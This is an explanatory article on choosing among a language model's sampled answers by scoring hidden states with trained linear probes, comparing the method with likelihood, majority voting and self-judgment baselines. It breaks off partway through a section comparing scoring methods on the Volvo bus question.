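# Reranking a language model's sampled answers with hidden-state probe scores

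## Picking one answer from many by reading the model's hidden states

Probe-based reranking chooses one answer when a language model has produced several to the same question. A small classifier, called a probe, takes numbers that the model computes internally while processing an answer and estimates the chance that the answer is correct. The method returns the answer with the highest estimate and leaves the language model unchanged.

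Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, give an example from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a freely downloadable chat model with about seven billion parameters. They asked it thirty times which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. The model answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the correct answer, once. A majority vote returns Caerleon, and so does a random pick 29 times in 30. The probe gave its highest score to the Blaenavon answer.

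The same table has four more cases like this. Asked who became famous for extravagant hats after her first American film musical in 1940, the model answered Betty Grable 27 times and Carmen Miranda, the correct answer, once. But the table includes only questions on which the probe succeeded. The researchers also scored it on every test question where one wrong answer made up at least half the samples and a correct answer appeared at least once. On those questions, the probe picked a correct answer 53% of the time, so the method can find an outnumbered correct answer, as it did with the Welsh town, but it does so less often than the table suggests.

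The candidate pool is the set of answers sampled from one model for one question, here the thirty town names. A selector is any rule that picks a single answer from that pool, such as majority voting or choosing the answer with the highest probe score.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it takes the text so far, including the question, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.44,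 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The system then chooses a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it chooses a token that marks the end.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. The same model with the same input therefore gives the same text each time, so repeating the question would not produce any new answers. Random sampling instead draws each token in proportion to its probability. In the toy example, "All" is still the most likely continuation, but a little over half the draws give something else.

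Temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the more probable tokens. The system divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature of 1 changes nothing, a lower one increases the differences between token probabilities, and a higher one reduces them. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and lowers "that" to 0.02. At 0.1, "all" reaches 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding, and at 10, the four words all have probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27.

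A single sampled token can change a whole answer, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. Once the model has produced "Charles", it computes the probability of "Darwin" with "Charles" in its input. In the Welsh question, the first token of the town's name likewise determines most of what follows, so an unlikely first token can lead the model to answer Blaenavon.

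Orgad and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, where the frequencies of answers in the pool roughly follow the model's probabilities. The correct town, Blaenavon, appeared once in thirty samples, which suggests a probability of around 3%, though one occurrence is too little evidence for an exact figure. A lower temperature would have made it much rarer. When the choice depends on one token, halving the temperature squares the odds, so 29 to 1 against would become 841 to 1 against, and a pool of thirty would rarely contain Blaenavon.

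### Hidden states and the linear probe

The model processes the text through a stack of layers. For every token in the question and the answer, each layer computes a vector of activations, typically a few thousand numbers long in models of this size. That vector is the hidden state for that layer and token position. Even a short answer produces hundreds of hidden states. Because each one depends only on the current and earlier tokens, the hidden state at the last token of "Blaenavon" can carry information about the question and the complete name, but not about the words that come after it.

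The model also computes its logits from hidden states. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the last step, in which a readout layer multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each token. Every logit is therefore a weighted sum of the same few thousand numbers, plus a constant. The readout layer uses the hidden state only to score possible next tokens, but someone with access to that state can apply other weights to it to estimate something else.

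A linear probe does just this. It has one weight for each number in the hidden state and one constant, and it computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The product w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid, or logistic function, is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An input of 0 gives 0.5, an input of 2 gives about 0.88 and an input of −2 gives about 0.12. The output p is the probe score, the estimated chance that the answer is correct. Training sets w and b using answers already marked right or wrong.

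The probe is limited to a weighted sum because a larger network trained on hidden states might learn to solve the task itself, and its success would then reveal little about the language model. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives the usual argument that a linear probe is simple enough to read what a state encodes without learning the task. If a linear probe separates right answers from wrong ones, the hidden states must already contain the difference in a form that one set of weights can pick out. The probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses that difference.

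### The procedure

With a trained probe in hand, the method has four steps:

1. Sample N answers to the question from the model, at a temperature high enough for them to differ.
2. For each answer, read the hidden state at a fixed layer and a fixed kind of token position.
3. Put each hidden state through the probe to get a score.
4. Return the answer with the highest score.

Orgad and colleagues used N = 30 and took the hidden state at the last token of the answer itself, which in the Welsh example is the end of the town's name rather than the end of the sentence. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used up to 1,000 samples per question. Sampling many answers and letting a checker choose one is an older method called best-of-N selection, but here the checker uses the model's activations instead of the text. The method therefore requires access to those activations, which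 commercial interfaces that return only text do not provide, as *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out.

The fourth step uses the order of the scores and ignores their size. A case from Gekhman and colleagues makes this plain. They asked Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 in question is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same designation, and the model was far more likely to write "BMW" (probability 0.761) than "Volvo" (0.012). The probe scores ran the other way:

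| Candidate answer | Correct? | Model's probability of writing it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |

"Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 samples. The researchers added it by hand because it is the gold answer, the reference answer recorded in the dataset. Without it, the procedure returns "Volvo", which is correct, with a score of 0.080. Taken at face value, that score means the answer is probably wrong, but it is still the highest in the pool, narrowly ahead of "BMW Group". The procedure could not have returned "Volvo Buses", the best answer, because a selector can only choose among answers the model has sampled.

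### Two reasons for doing it

One reason to rerank answers this way is to improve accuracy by using more computation, without retraining the model. This works if the sampled answers often include a correct one and the selector can identify it. Researchers had studied sampling and selection mostly on reasoning problems such as mathematics, where attempts can follow different routes. Gekhman and colleagues note that it was less obvious whether the idea would help with short factual answers, where there is little reasoning to vary. On such questions, measured results range from gains of several percentage points over greedy decoding to almost no advantage over a majority vote.

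The other reason is diagnostic. Orgad and colleagues compared what a model's hidden states encode with what it usually writes. If selection by probe score is about as accurate as greedy decoding, the model is already producing the answers that its hidden states mark as correct. If selection by probe score is clearly more accurate, the hidden states hold information that the usual output does not show. The improvement was largest where the model had no tendency to produce the right answer, which they took as evidence of a gap between internal encoding and outward behaviour.

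The paper explicitly describes the selector as a "diagnostic tool", not a proposed remedy for errors. This is not wholly consistent with its appendix of practical advice, which lists resampling and taking the probe's top answer as one possible treatment for questions that a model consistently gets wrong.

Gekhman and colleagues pursue both aims, and for the diagnostic one they define "hidden knowledge". A model has hidden knowledge when some scoring method that uses its internal computations ranks correct answers above incorrect ones more reliably than any method that uses only its token probabilities. They argue that this matters partly because recovering facts the model stores but does not express might make it more useful, and partly because those facts might surface unexpectedly and reveal something sensitive. *LUMOS* (2026) uses probe scores only for diagnosis, without selecting an answer.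 It reports the average probe score over correct answers as a measure of how much knowledge a model retains, regardless of what the model writes.

Someone who only wants correct answers doesn't need to know why the probe works, but someone making a claim about what the model encodes does. A small experiment in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows how hard this can be to determine. The author sampled four answers to each question and let a probe choose one. On the 39 held-out questions whose samples included both correct and incorrect answers, the probe chose correctly 34 times, against 23 expected from random choice. A selector that used only surface features, such as answer length and whether the answer hit the token limit, chose correctly 35 times. Much of the probe's gain over chance could therefore have come from avoiding unfinished answers. When the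 author resampled until all four answers to each question were complete, the probe chose correctly on 27 of 32 questions and the surface-feature selector on 24, a difference too small to interpret at that sample size.

Researchers also disagree about what the hidden states encode. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that they mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored associations, and only incidentally whether the result is true. In its experiments, the model produced wrong answers that rested on a strong association through nearly the same internal steps as right ones. Caerleon, a town in southeast Wales with well-known Roman remains, looks like this kind of error. The probe still distinguished it from Blaenavon, but this is only weak evidence against the strong version of the argument, since the example was picked because the probe succeeded.

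A probe may also detect something that is not specific to the model, such as signs that a question is easy. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested whether a model's own hidden states predict its correctness better than other models' hidden states do. On factual questions where the models disagreed, the model's own hidden states predicted better by about 5%. This supports the idea that they contain information private to the model, but the advantage is modest.

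Xi and colleagues studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They concluded that their probe mainly indicated which questions a model could answer and was much weaker at indicating which of its answers to a given question was right. They kept the probe score as a measure of confidence but stopped using it to choose among answers.

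## Training the probe that scores the answers

Fitting a probe to a set of graded answers is routine. Orgad and colleagues used logistic regression from scikit-learn, a standard Python library, with the default settings, and saw no significant difference when they tried other settings. It is harder to decide which hidden state should represent an answer and which right and wrong answers to train the probe on. A probe learns whatever separates the right answers from the wrong ones in its training set, which could be something other than correctness.

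### Which token to read

A chat model asked for the capital of Connecticut may reply that it is Hartford and then describe the city. Each token of that reply has its own hidden states. Many earlier probes used the hidden states at the last token of the reply or of the question. Orgad and colleagues compared these positions with the "exact answer tokens" ("Hartford" in this example), which are the tokens whose alteration would change whether the answer is correct.

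They let four models answer questions freely, using greedy decoding, and trained a probe at each position to predict which answers were correct. Their measure was pooled AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one when answers to all questions are mixed together. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the results on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions:

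| Token the probe reads | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Token after the exact answer | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The choice of token makes a large difference for Mistral-7B-Instruct, and an even larger one on arithmetic word problems, where its probe goes from 0.74 at the end of the reply to 0.92 at the exact answer. The probe for the base version of Mistral, which has not been trained as a chat assistant, gains almost nothing on trivia (0.84 against 0.83). On a few of the other datasets, another position does slightly better. The exact answer is a safe default, but how much it helps depends on the model and the task.

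A probe reading the state at the end of the question could not choose between sampled answers, because the model computes that state before writing any of the answer. All thirty samples about the Welsh town share the same state, so the probe would give Caerleon and Blaenavon identical scores.

It still reaches 0.76 because this test uses one greedy answer per question. Whether that answer is right depends partly on how well the model handles the question, and the state at the end of the question can carry information about that. Orgad and colleagues interpret the strong signal right after the prompt this way. The signal then weakens as the reply begins and peaks at the answer, where the state can combine the question with the particular name. It rises again toward the end of the reply but stays below that peak.

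The researchers had to find the exact answer in each reply before reading it, so they searched for the gold answer. If it was missing, they prompted Mistral-7B-Instruct to copy out the short answer and checked that the copied words occurred in the reply, trying up to five times. They dropped questions for which this failed. Someone using the method on new questions has no gold answer to search for and must extract every answer by prompting. In a trial on 1,000 trivia samples, the four models successfully extracted answers from their own replies 95% to 99% of the time.

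This procedure tends to locate right answers by matching and wrong ones by prompting. If the two methods systematically pick different token positions, the probe could use that difference to tell right answers from wrong ones. This is less worrying because using the following token instead changes the AUROC by at most 0.01 on trivia.

Gekhman and colleagues avoided most of the problem by instructing the model to reply with only the name. To score an answer, they ran the question and answer through the model as though it had just generated the answer, so they could also score answers it had never sampled. They also tried prompting the model to verify the answer and using the hidden states from that prompt instead, and the probe performed similarly.

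Long solutions to math problems give a probe more token positions to read from. In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) trained a separate classifier for each of the first 32 and last 32 tokens at five layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The classifiers predicted correctness better near the end, where a worked solution normally states its result. Those for the first few tokens also did better than chance, especially on competition problems. Almost none of the solution exists at that point, so the likely explanation is again that some problems are easier for the model than others. Their final system reads the last 16 tokens at all five layers and averages the 80 scores.

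Yudin summarizes the whole answer instead of selecting one token position. Each of eight evenly spaced layers supplies three vectors: the mean of the activations across the answer, their standard deviation, and the final token's activations. Compressing each of these 24 vectors to 256 numbers gives the probe 6,144 inputs per answer.

### Which layer to read

Researchers usually train one probe per layer and keep the one that does best on questions used for neither training nor the final test. In a 32-layer model, the layer that does best on any set of questions does so partly by luck, so choosing it on the test questions would overstate the probe's accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues set aside 189 to 198 questions per model for this choice.

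In their three models, the probe's ranking of answers improved through the early layers and then mostly leveled off, typically from about layer 11 or 12 of 32. The last layers, which feed into the choice of the next token, often showed a tiny drop. Orgad and colleagues likewise found the best results in middle to later layers. Because performance varies so little over this range, choosing a slightly worse layer makes little difference. The part of the layer that the probe reads also seems to matter little. Orgad and colleagues tried three components and saw no significant difference.

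The evidence on math is less consistent. Piotrowski and colleagues found no significant difference between the layers they tested, which started halfway through the network. Yudin, working with the instruction-tuned version of the same model, reports that the signal is spread across layers for factual recall but concentrated in the final third for mathematical reasoning. Piotrowski and colleagues fitted a separate classifier to each layer, while Yudin gave one probe several layers together, and a layer that is sufficient on its own can still add little when combined with later ones.

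### Which answers to train on

The simplest training set pairs each question with its gold answer and an invented wrong one. For the Welsh question, the pair might be Blaenavon and Lima. Gekhman and colleagues argue against this method because a model is usually very unlikely to produce the invented answer. The probe can then tell the two apart by how likely each answer is, without learning to detect which is correct. Such a probe would not help select the right answer in a case like the Welsh one, where the wrong answer, Caerleon, was much more likely than the right one.

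A second approach is to let the model answer the questions and to grade what it produces. The wrong answers are then ones the model really gives. Orgad and colleagues built their training data like this, with one greedy answer per question. Gekhman and colleagues see a different risk here, which they set out by asking whether the model knows the answer to a question and whether a given answer is correct:

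| | The model knows the answer to the question | The model does not know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct | Known and correct | Unknown and correct |
| The answer is wrong | Known and wrong | Unknown and wrong |

A model mostly answers correctly when it knows the answer and wrongly when it does not, so most of its graded answers fall into two of the four cells, "known and correct" and "unknown and wrong". A probe can separate these two cells by recognizing which questions the model knows the answer to, without learning anything about individual answers. This probe would warn reasonably well that an answer may be wrong, but it would not help choose between Caerleon and Blaenavon, because both are answers to the same question.

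Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained only on questions that the model probably knew, a recipe they call knowledge-aware probing. They carried it out as follows:

1. Generate a greedy answer to each training question and keep the questions where it exactly matches the gold answer.
2. Use that greedy answer as the correct example.
3. Sample 200 more answers at temperature 2, which makes errors more likely even on familiar questions.
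4. Grade the samples with another language model, discard questions that produced no wrong answer, and pick one wrong answer at random from each of the rest.

Every question contributes one right and one wrong answer, so the probe can't use a question's difficulty to tell them apart. The recipe assumes that a correct greedy answer reflects knowledge, though it could be a lucky guess. The researchers reduced that chance by using questions with many possible answers, about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They avoided questions about capitals, for example, because there are only about 200 to guess from.

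They acknowledge the main gap in this argument: they did not test whether the possible risks they described in the other approaches affected their own setup. Their results therefore do not show how much the recipe helped. The probe that Orgad and colleagues trained on ordinary graded answers could still find correct answers that were outnumbered by wrong ones, such as Blaenavon. Training on graded answers evidently does not prevent a probe from learning to tell apart answers to the same question, though it may make the probe worse at it.

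A weakness of the knowledge-aware recipe is that likelihood and correctness also go together in its training set, much as they do with invented answers. The correct example is always the greedy answer, which is normally among the most likely answers, and the wrong one is sampled at high temperature. The probe still ranked answers better than sequence likelihood did for all three models and all four kinds of question, so it must have learned more than likelihood. The training and test questions also differ, because the probe trains on questions that greedy decoding gets right, but greedy decoding was right on only about a fifth of the test questions.

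All three approaches depend on accurate grading. A grader that accepts only the gold answer's exact wording will mark many correct paraphrases as wrong. Gekhman and colleagues found that exact matching accepted only 19% to 40% of correct answers, depending on the kind of question. Their grading model, Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, accepted nearly all of them, and 91% to 100% of the answers it accepted were correct. If exact matching had supplied the wrong answers for training, the training data could have labeled "Volvo Buses" as correct and "Volvo" as an error.

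### How many questions

Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 questions, 500 of each of four kinds. A probe trained on half as many performed almost as well, which they took as a sign that more data was unnecessary. They also tried a separate probe for each kind of question, reached similar conclusions and settled on a single probe for all four. Piotrowski and colleagues used 1,000 examples per math dataset. Orgad and colleagues had 10,000 training questions for most of their datasets, but about 1,500 to 2,000 for the smallest.

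A training set of 2,000 questions with two answers each gives 4,000 labels, which is small for a classifier with thousands of inputs. A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so a probe on that model has 4,096 weights. Such a probe can usually fit its training labels almost perfectly even if it has found nothing useful, so training accuracy doesn't show how good it is. In one test on Qwen3-32B, a larger model, the probe of Gekhman and colleagues classified 99.9% of its training answers correctly but only 64.0% of its test answers. The default settings in scikit-learn limit overfitting by penalizing large weights, which makes the probe less likely to rely heavily on quirks of a few examples.

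The probe can also be nonlinear. Piotrowski and colleagues preferred gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small sets of if-then rules, because these gave the best and most robust results in early trials that included logistic regression. They were checking math solutions, so trees may not work best for short factual answers.

### Scoring answers singly or in pairs

Logistic regression treats each answer separately. If p is the probe score, a correct answer adds −log p to the training loss and an incorrect answer adds −log(1 − p). Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total. A correct answer adds about 0.11 if its score is 0.9 and about 2.30 if its score is 0.1. The probe therefore learns to score correct answers high and incorrect ones low, on a scale common to all questions.

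Selection requires less than that, because a correct answer only has to outscore the wrong answers to its own question. A ranking loss trains for this directly. For one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, the loss used by a method called RankNet is

loss = log(1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂)))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the values of w·h + b, before the sigmoid, for the correct and the incorrect answer. The loss depends only on s₁ − s₂. The loss is 0.69 when the two values are equal, approaches zero as s₁ rises further above s₂, and grows as s₁ falls further below s₂.

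The bus question from the previous section shows the difference. The probe scored "Volvo", the correct answer, at 0.080 and "BMW Group" at 0.065. If this were a training pair, the logistic loss for "Volvo" would be 2.53, which is high because the score is low. The ranking loss for the pair would be 0.59, slightly lower than for a tie, because "Volvo" already scores higher. Logistic training would strongly favor raising the score of "Volvo", perhaps by making the probe more favorable to every answer to such questions. That change would not reduce the ranking loss, which falls only when the gap between the two scores widens.

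The gap s₁ − s₂ equals w·(h₁ − h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the two hidden states. The constant b cancels, and so does anything the two states share, such as a component that reflects the difficulty of the question. Training with this loss is equivalent to logistic regression on differences between hidden states.

In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to judging which of two texts is better. They gave a model both texts followed by a sentence naming Choice 1 as better, then repeated this with Choice 2, and took the hidden state at the last token each time. They removed the average effect of the words "1" and "2" from these states, then subtracted one state from the other to remove the features that both versions share. The main remaining difference should then be whether the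 sentence agreed with the model's own judgment.

Probes trained on these differences agreed with human ratings more closely than the model's prompted judgments did. With the same number of labeled examples, they also outperformed fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 models. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the subtraction, because prompting and fine-tuning differ from the probes in many other ways. The model also received the texts side by side, whereas a probe normally scores sampled answers one at a time.

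Yudin trained a linear probe with RankNet, a ranking loss, on pools of four answers sampled from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the preprint's abstract, Yudin reports that an ordinary classifier can have a higher AUROC than a ranking probe and still select worse answers. This contradicts the assumption, stated in a footnote by Piotrowski and colleagues, that AUROC directly reflects how well a score will work for picking the best of several answers. Pooled AUROC also rises when a classifier separates easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose among answers to the same question. Yudin's finding is consistent with how AUROC is calculated, but it rests on one model and needs replication.

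The knowledge-aware recipe achieves part of the same effect with ordinary logistic loss. Each question supplies one right and one wrong answer, so a feature that depends only on the question cannot predict the label. Logistic loss still fits one scale across all questions, whereas a ranking loss leaves the overall level of the scores undetermined. Logistic loss is therefore the better choice if the score will also be used to estimate confidence, for instance to decline to answer when even the best candidate looks doubtful. A ranking loss also gets no training signal from questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong.

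### Checking for facts learned in training

A probe might learn facts from its training examples. For instance, if a training example identifies a woman's husband, the probe could use that fact to recognize the right answer when a test question asks whom he married. The score is meant to measure what the language model encodes, but it would then partly reflect what the probe had learned.

Gekhman and colleagues state that no subject (what a question asks about) or object (its answer) appears in both their training and test data, but the filters they describe in detail are narrower. They removed training questions that also occurred in the test set. For relations such as marriage, where the subject and answer are the same type of thing, they also ensured that no subject of a training question was an answer in the test set, and vice versa. These filters alone would still allow the same manufacturer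 or record label to be the answer to different questions in both sets, so a probe could learn that a particular company is often correct.

They also tested for leakage directly by training classifiers on the text of the questions and answers, without the model's internal processing. One set of classifiers used word counts weighted by how rare each word is, and the other used the average of the fixed vectors that Qwen3-32B assigns to tokens before its first layer. For each, they tried logistic regression and two neural networks. If the training examples contained facts that helped with the test questions, these classifiers should have done better than chance.

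On test data with one right and one wrong answer per question, all six scored between 49.1% and 50.9%, although they had fitted at least 95.6% of their training examples. The probe on the hidden states scored 64.0%. This is good evidence that the probe relies on something the model computes, and it also addresses the concern about repeated companies that the listed filters might have missed. The probe could be relying on likelihood, but this result does not establish what it uses.

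This test is harder than selection in one respect, because the probe must score each answer on the correct side of a fixed threshold. An accuracy of 64.0% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the probe is poor at selecting correct answers. Both correct answers in the bus example would fall on the wrong side of the threshold, even though they rank first.

### Using a probe on other tasks

A probe that had learned a general signal of truth would work on questions unlike those in its training set. Orgad and colleagues tested this on ten datasets covering factual recall, questions with supporting text, common-sense reasoning, arithmetic and the sentiment of film reviews. For each dataset, they took the best token and layer, trained probes there on each of the other datasets, and measured how well those probes detected errors on the original dataset.

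Most of the transferred probes did better than chance, but they rarely beat a simple baseline that needs no training, the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens. A low value means that the model gave at least one part of its answer a weak score. On TriviaQA, this baseline reaches an AUROC of 0.75 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, against 0.85 for a probe trained on TriviaQA itself. Most of the information that seemed to transfer between tasks was therefore available from the model's output scores.

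Probes transferred mainly between tasks that call for similar skills, such as among three datasets of factual recall and among three that test common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness rather than a universal one. Some results did not fit this account. For example, transfer between trivia and math worked better in one direction than in the other, which they did not explain.

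The scoring in this experiment was also generous. The researchers counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, reasoning that a reversed signal is still informative. That is reasonable for studying what hidden states encode, but a selector with a reversed probe would tend to return wrong answers, and its user would need labeled examples from the new task to discover the reversal.

Later work qualifies this result without overturning it. Yudin found that one probe trained on a mixture of trivia and math could match separate probes for each. This suggests that a single set of weights can handle quite different tasks if the training data covers them, but it doesn't show that a probe will work on a task it wasn't trained on. Maiya and colleagues report that their probes generalize when the subject matter changes, and that they held up better than prompting on examples designed to mislead a judge, though both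 methods lost accuracy. Their probes compared two texts at a time, so the results don't establish whether a probe trained on trivia would select well among answers to medical questions, for example.

A probe must be retrained for each new language model, because its weights are fitted to one model's hidden states. If only the subject changes, it is safer to label some answers from the new subject and compare the existing probe with the logit baseline before relying on the probe.

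## Other ways to pick an answer from the same samples

A probe needs labeled answers and access to the model's activations. Other selectors need less, so a probe is worth training only if it picks better answers than they do from the same samples.

Random choice is the lowest baseline, but its accuracy depends on whether it draws from all the samples or only from the distinct answers. On the Welsh question, drawing from the thirty samples picks the correct answer one time in thirty, while drawing from the two distinct town names would pick it half the time. Greedy decoding is the usual reference point, although it is not strictly a selector because the greedy answer may not be among the samples.

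### Sequence likelihood

The model's token probabilities already give every answer a score. For an answer a with n tokens, the sequence likelihood is

P(a|q) = P(a₁|q) × P(a₂|q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ|q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

One method scores each sampled answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. It then picks the answer with the largest product. This requires token probabilities, which some commercial interfaces supply, but no labels or training.

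This selector fails whenever the model's most probable answer is wrong, as with Caerleon. It also penalizes longer answers, because each extra token multiplies the product by at most 1. If the calculation omits the end-of-answer marker, "Volvo Buses" can never outscore "Volvo", because it starts with the same tokens and adds more.

Length normalization removes this penalty by taking the nth root:

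P_norm(a|q) = P(a|q)^(1/n)

The result is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Its logarithm, the mean log-probability, is a common way to rank generated text, as Jain, Deoras and colleagues (2023) note in *Lightweight reranking for language model generations*. The drawback is that predictable tokens can make up for an improbable one. On the bus question, Gemma 2 9B was roughly ten times as likely to write "Volvo" as "BMW Group", but the normalized score for "Volvo" was slightly lower, at 0.110 against 0.114. The published figures are consistent with two tokens for "Volvo" and three for "BMW Group", so the scores would be the square root and cube root of the answers' respective probabilities.

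Token probabilities can be even less useful for long outputs. In *SCATR*, Shyamal, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) tested several confidence measures based on these probabilities in coding and mathematics. The measures often did little better than picking an answer at random.

### Likelihood as a control

Sampling favors likely answers, and a probe might only pick out the most likely one. Such a probe could still outperform greedy decoding, which doesn't always find the most likely answer. Suppose the two tokens of one answer have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those of another have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses the first answer's first token and so misses the second answer, which has a probability of 0.36 compared with 0.20 for the first.

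This happens with real questions, even when the answers are only names. Gekhman and colleagues found that the most likely sampled answer was correct more often than the greedy one for all three of their main models. An improvement over greedy decoding is therefore not enough to show that a probe detects correctness, which is why they included selection by likelihood in their comparison.

The control is especially important for their probe because likelihood and correctness were correlated in its training data. A probe that passes this test could still rely on another shortcut, such as scoring famous names higher.

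### Majority voting

Majority voting returns the answer with the most samples:

â = the answer a that maximizes the number of samples i with aᵢ = a

Majority voting needs only the text of the answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) popularized the method under the name self-consistency. It sampled several written-out solutions to each problem and kept the most common final answer. The rationale is that different correct solutions should reach the same answer, while mistaken ones are less likely to agree.

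That argument is weaker for short factual answers, which contain no separate lines of reasoning. At a temperature of 1, an answer's expected share of the votes is its likelihood summed over all its wordings. Voting and ranking by likelihood will then usually select the same answer, unless the leading answers are close or the vote combines different wordings. The two methods can differ much more on reasoning problems, because a vote adds up many solutions that are each very improbable.

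Majority voting fails when a wrong answer is the most common one among the samples, and this can happen even when the samples strongly agree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measured the correlation between agreement among samples and the correctness of the majority answer in twelve combinations of models and benchmarks, and found that it was always positive but never above 0.6. In one comparison, about half the majority answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong, both for OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and for a smaller "nano" model.

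Voting also depends on deciding which answers count as the same. If a program compares exact strings, it counts votes for "BMW" and "BMW Group" separately. Ignoring capital letters and punctuation helps with trivial differences but not with this one.

*Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) used a separate language inference model to merge answers by meaning. For each pair, this model labels whether the first answer entails, contradicts or is neutral toward the second, then does the same in the other direction. The program goes through the answers in order and compares each one with the first member of every existing cluster. A cluster fits if neither direction gives a contradiction. The program adds the answer to the first cluster that fits, or starts a new one if none does. The procedure takes fairly little compute, but the clusters can depend on the order of the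 answers, and a mistake by the inference model can merge answers that name different people or places.

A fair comparison with voting merges equivalent answers without using the gold answer. If researchers merge answers by asking a grader which ones match the gold answer, they give voting an unfair advantage, because all the wordings of the correct answer pool their votes while different wordings of the same wrong answer remain separate.

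Jain and colleagues extended voting to outputs that rarely match exactly, such as programs and translations. They score each output by its average similarity to the others:

score(i) = (1/(M − 1)) × the sum of Sim(i, j) over all other outputs j

Here M is the number of outputs. If Sim is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, this ranks answers the same way majority voting does. Their simplest alternative counts the distinct tokens that two outputs share and divides by the size of the vocabulary. This suits names less well, because "Betty Grable" would gain support from "Betty Hutton", a different person.

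### Asking the model to judge its answer

A model can also assess an answer after producing it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) introduced the score P(True), for which the model reads a question and a proposed answer and chooses between "True" and "False". Gekhman and colleagues labeled the two options "A : CORRECT" and "B: INCORRECT" and told the model to return only the letter. They didn't let it write anything, but read the logits of the two letters, z_A and z_B, and applied softmax to those two alone:

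P(True) = e^(z_A) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B)) = sigmoid(z_A − z_B)

P(True) uses only the probabilities of "A" and "B", so it doesn't fall when the model gives some probability to an irrelevant token. If "A" has a probability of 0.30 and "B" 0.10, P(True) is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75.

If a model's logits are weighted sums of its final hidden state, then z_A − z_B is too. P(True) is then a linear probe at the end of the judging prompt, with weights that come from the model's original training. A trained probe can use other layers and fit its weights to graded answers, but it then depends on those answers.

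P(True) requires no labels, but it does require access to logits and another run of the model for each distinct answer. It can also separate the candidates poorly. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* found that without worked examples in the prompt, scores were typically close to 50% and poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often the answers were correct. The paper also describes showing the model five other samples for the same question to improve its judgment.

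Cao and colleagues turned the merged answers into a multiple-choice question, with "None of the above" as the last option, and used the probability of an option's letter as its score. On TriviaQA, this raised pooled AUROC from 0.832 for P(True) to 0.927 with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.737 to 0.930 with Gemma-3-12B. When they listed the samples as separate options without merging them, the Qwen2.5-7B result fell to 0.903. These results suggest that P(True) does worse because it judges each answer in isolation. They don't show how well the multiple-choice version picks among the samples for a question, because Cao and colleagues used it to assess the greedy answer and computed AUROC over all questions together.

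The last option is to have the model write a confidence score for each answer, for example from 0 to 100. This works through any interface that returns text, but models tend to write high scores even for wrong answers, and answers with the same score can't be ranked against each other. Gekhman and colleagues tried several scales, found that all performed poorly on their factual questions, and used P(True) instead. They note that written scores have mainly proved useful in reasoning tasks.

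### The Volvo question under four scores

To compare scoring methods, Gekhman and colleagues used a pair-ranking score, K. For one question, it is the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score:

K = (number of pairs with S(correct) > S(incorrect)) / (number of correct-incorrect pairs)

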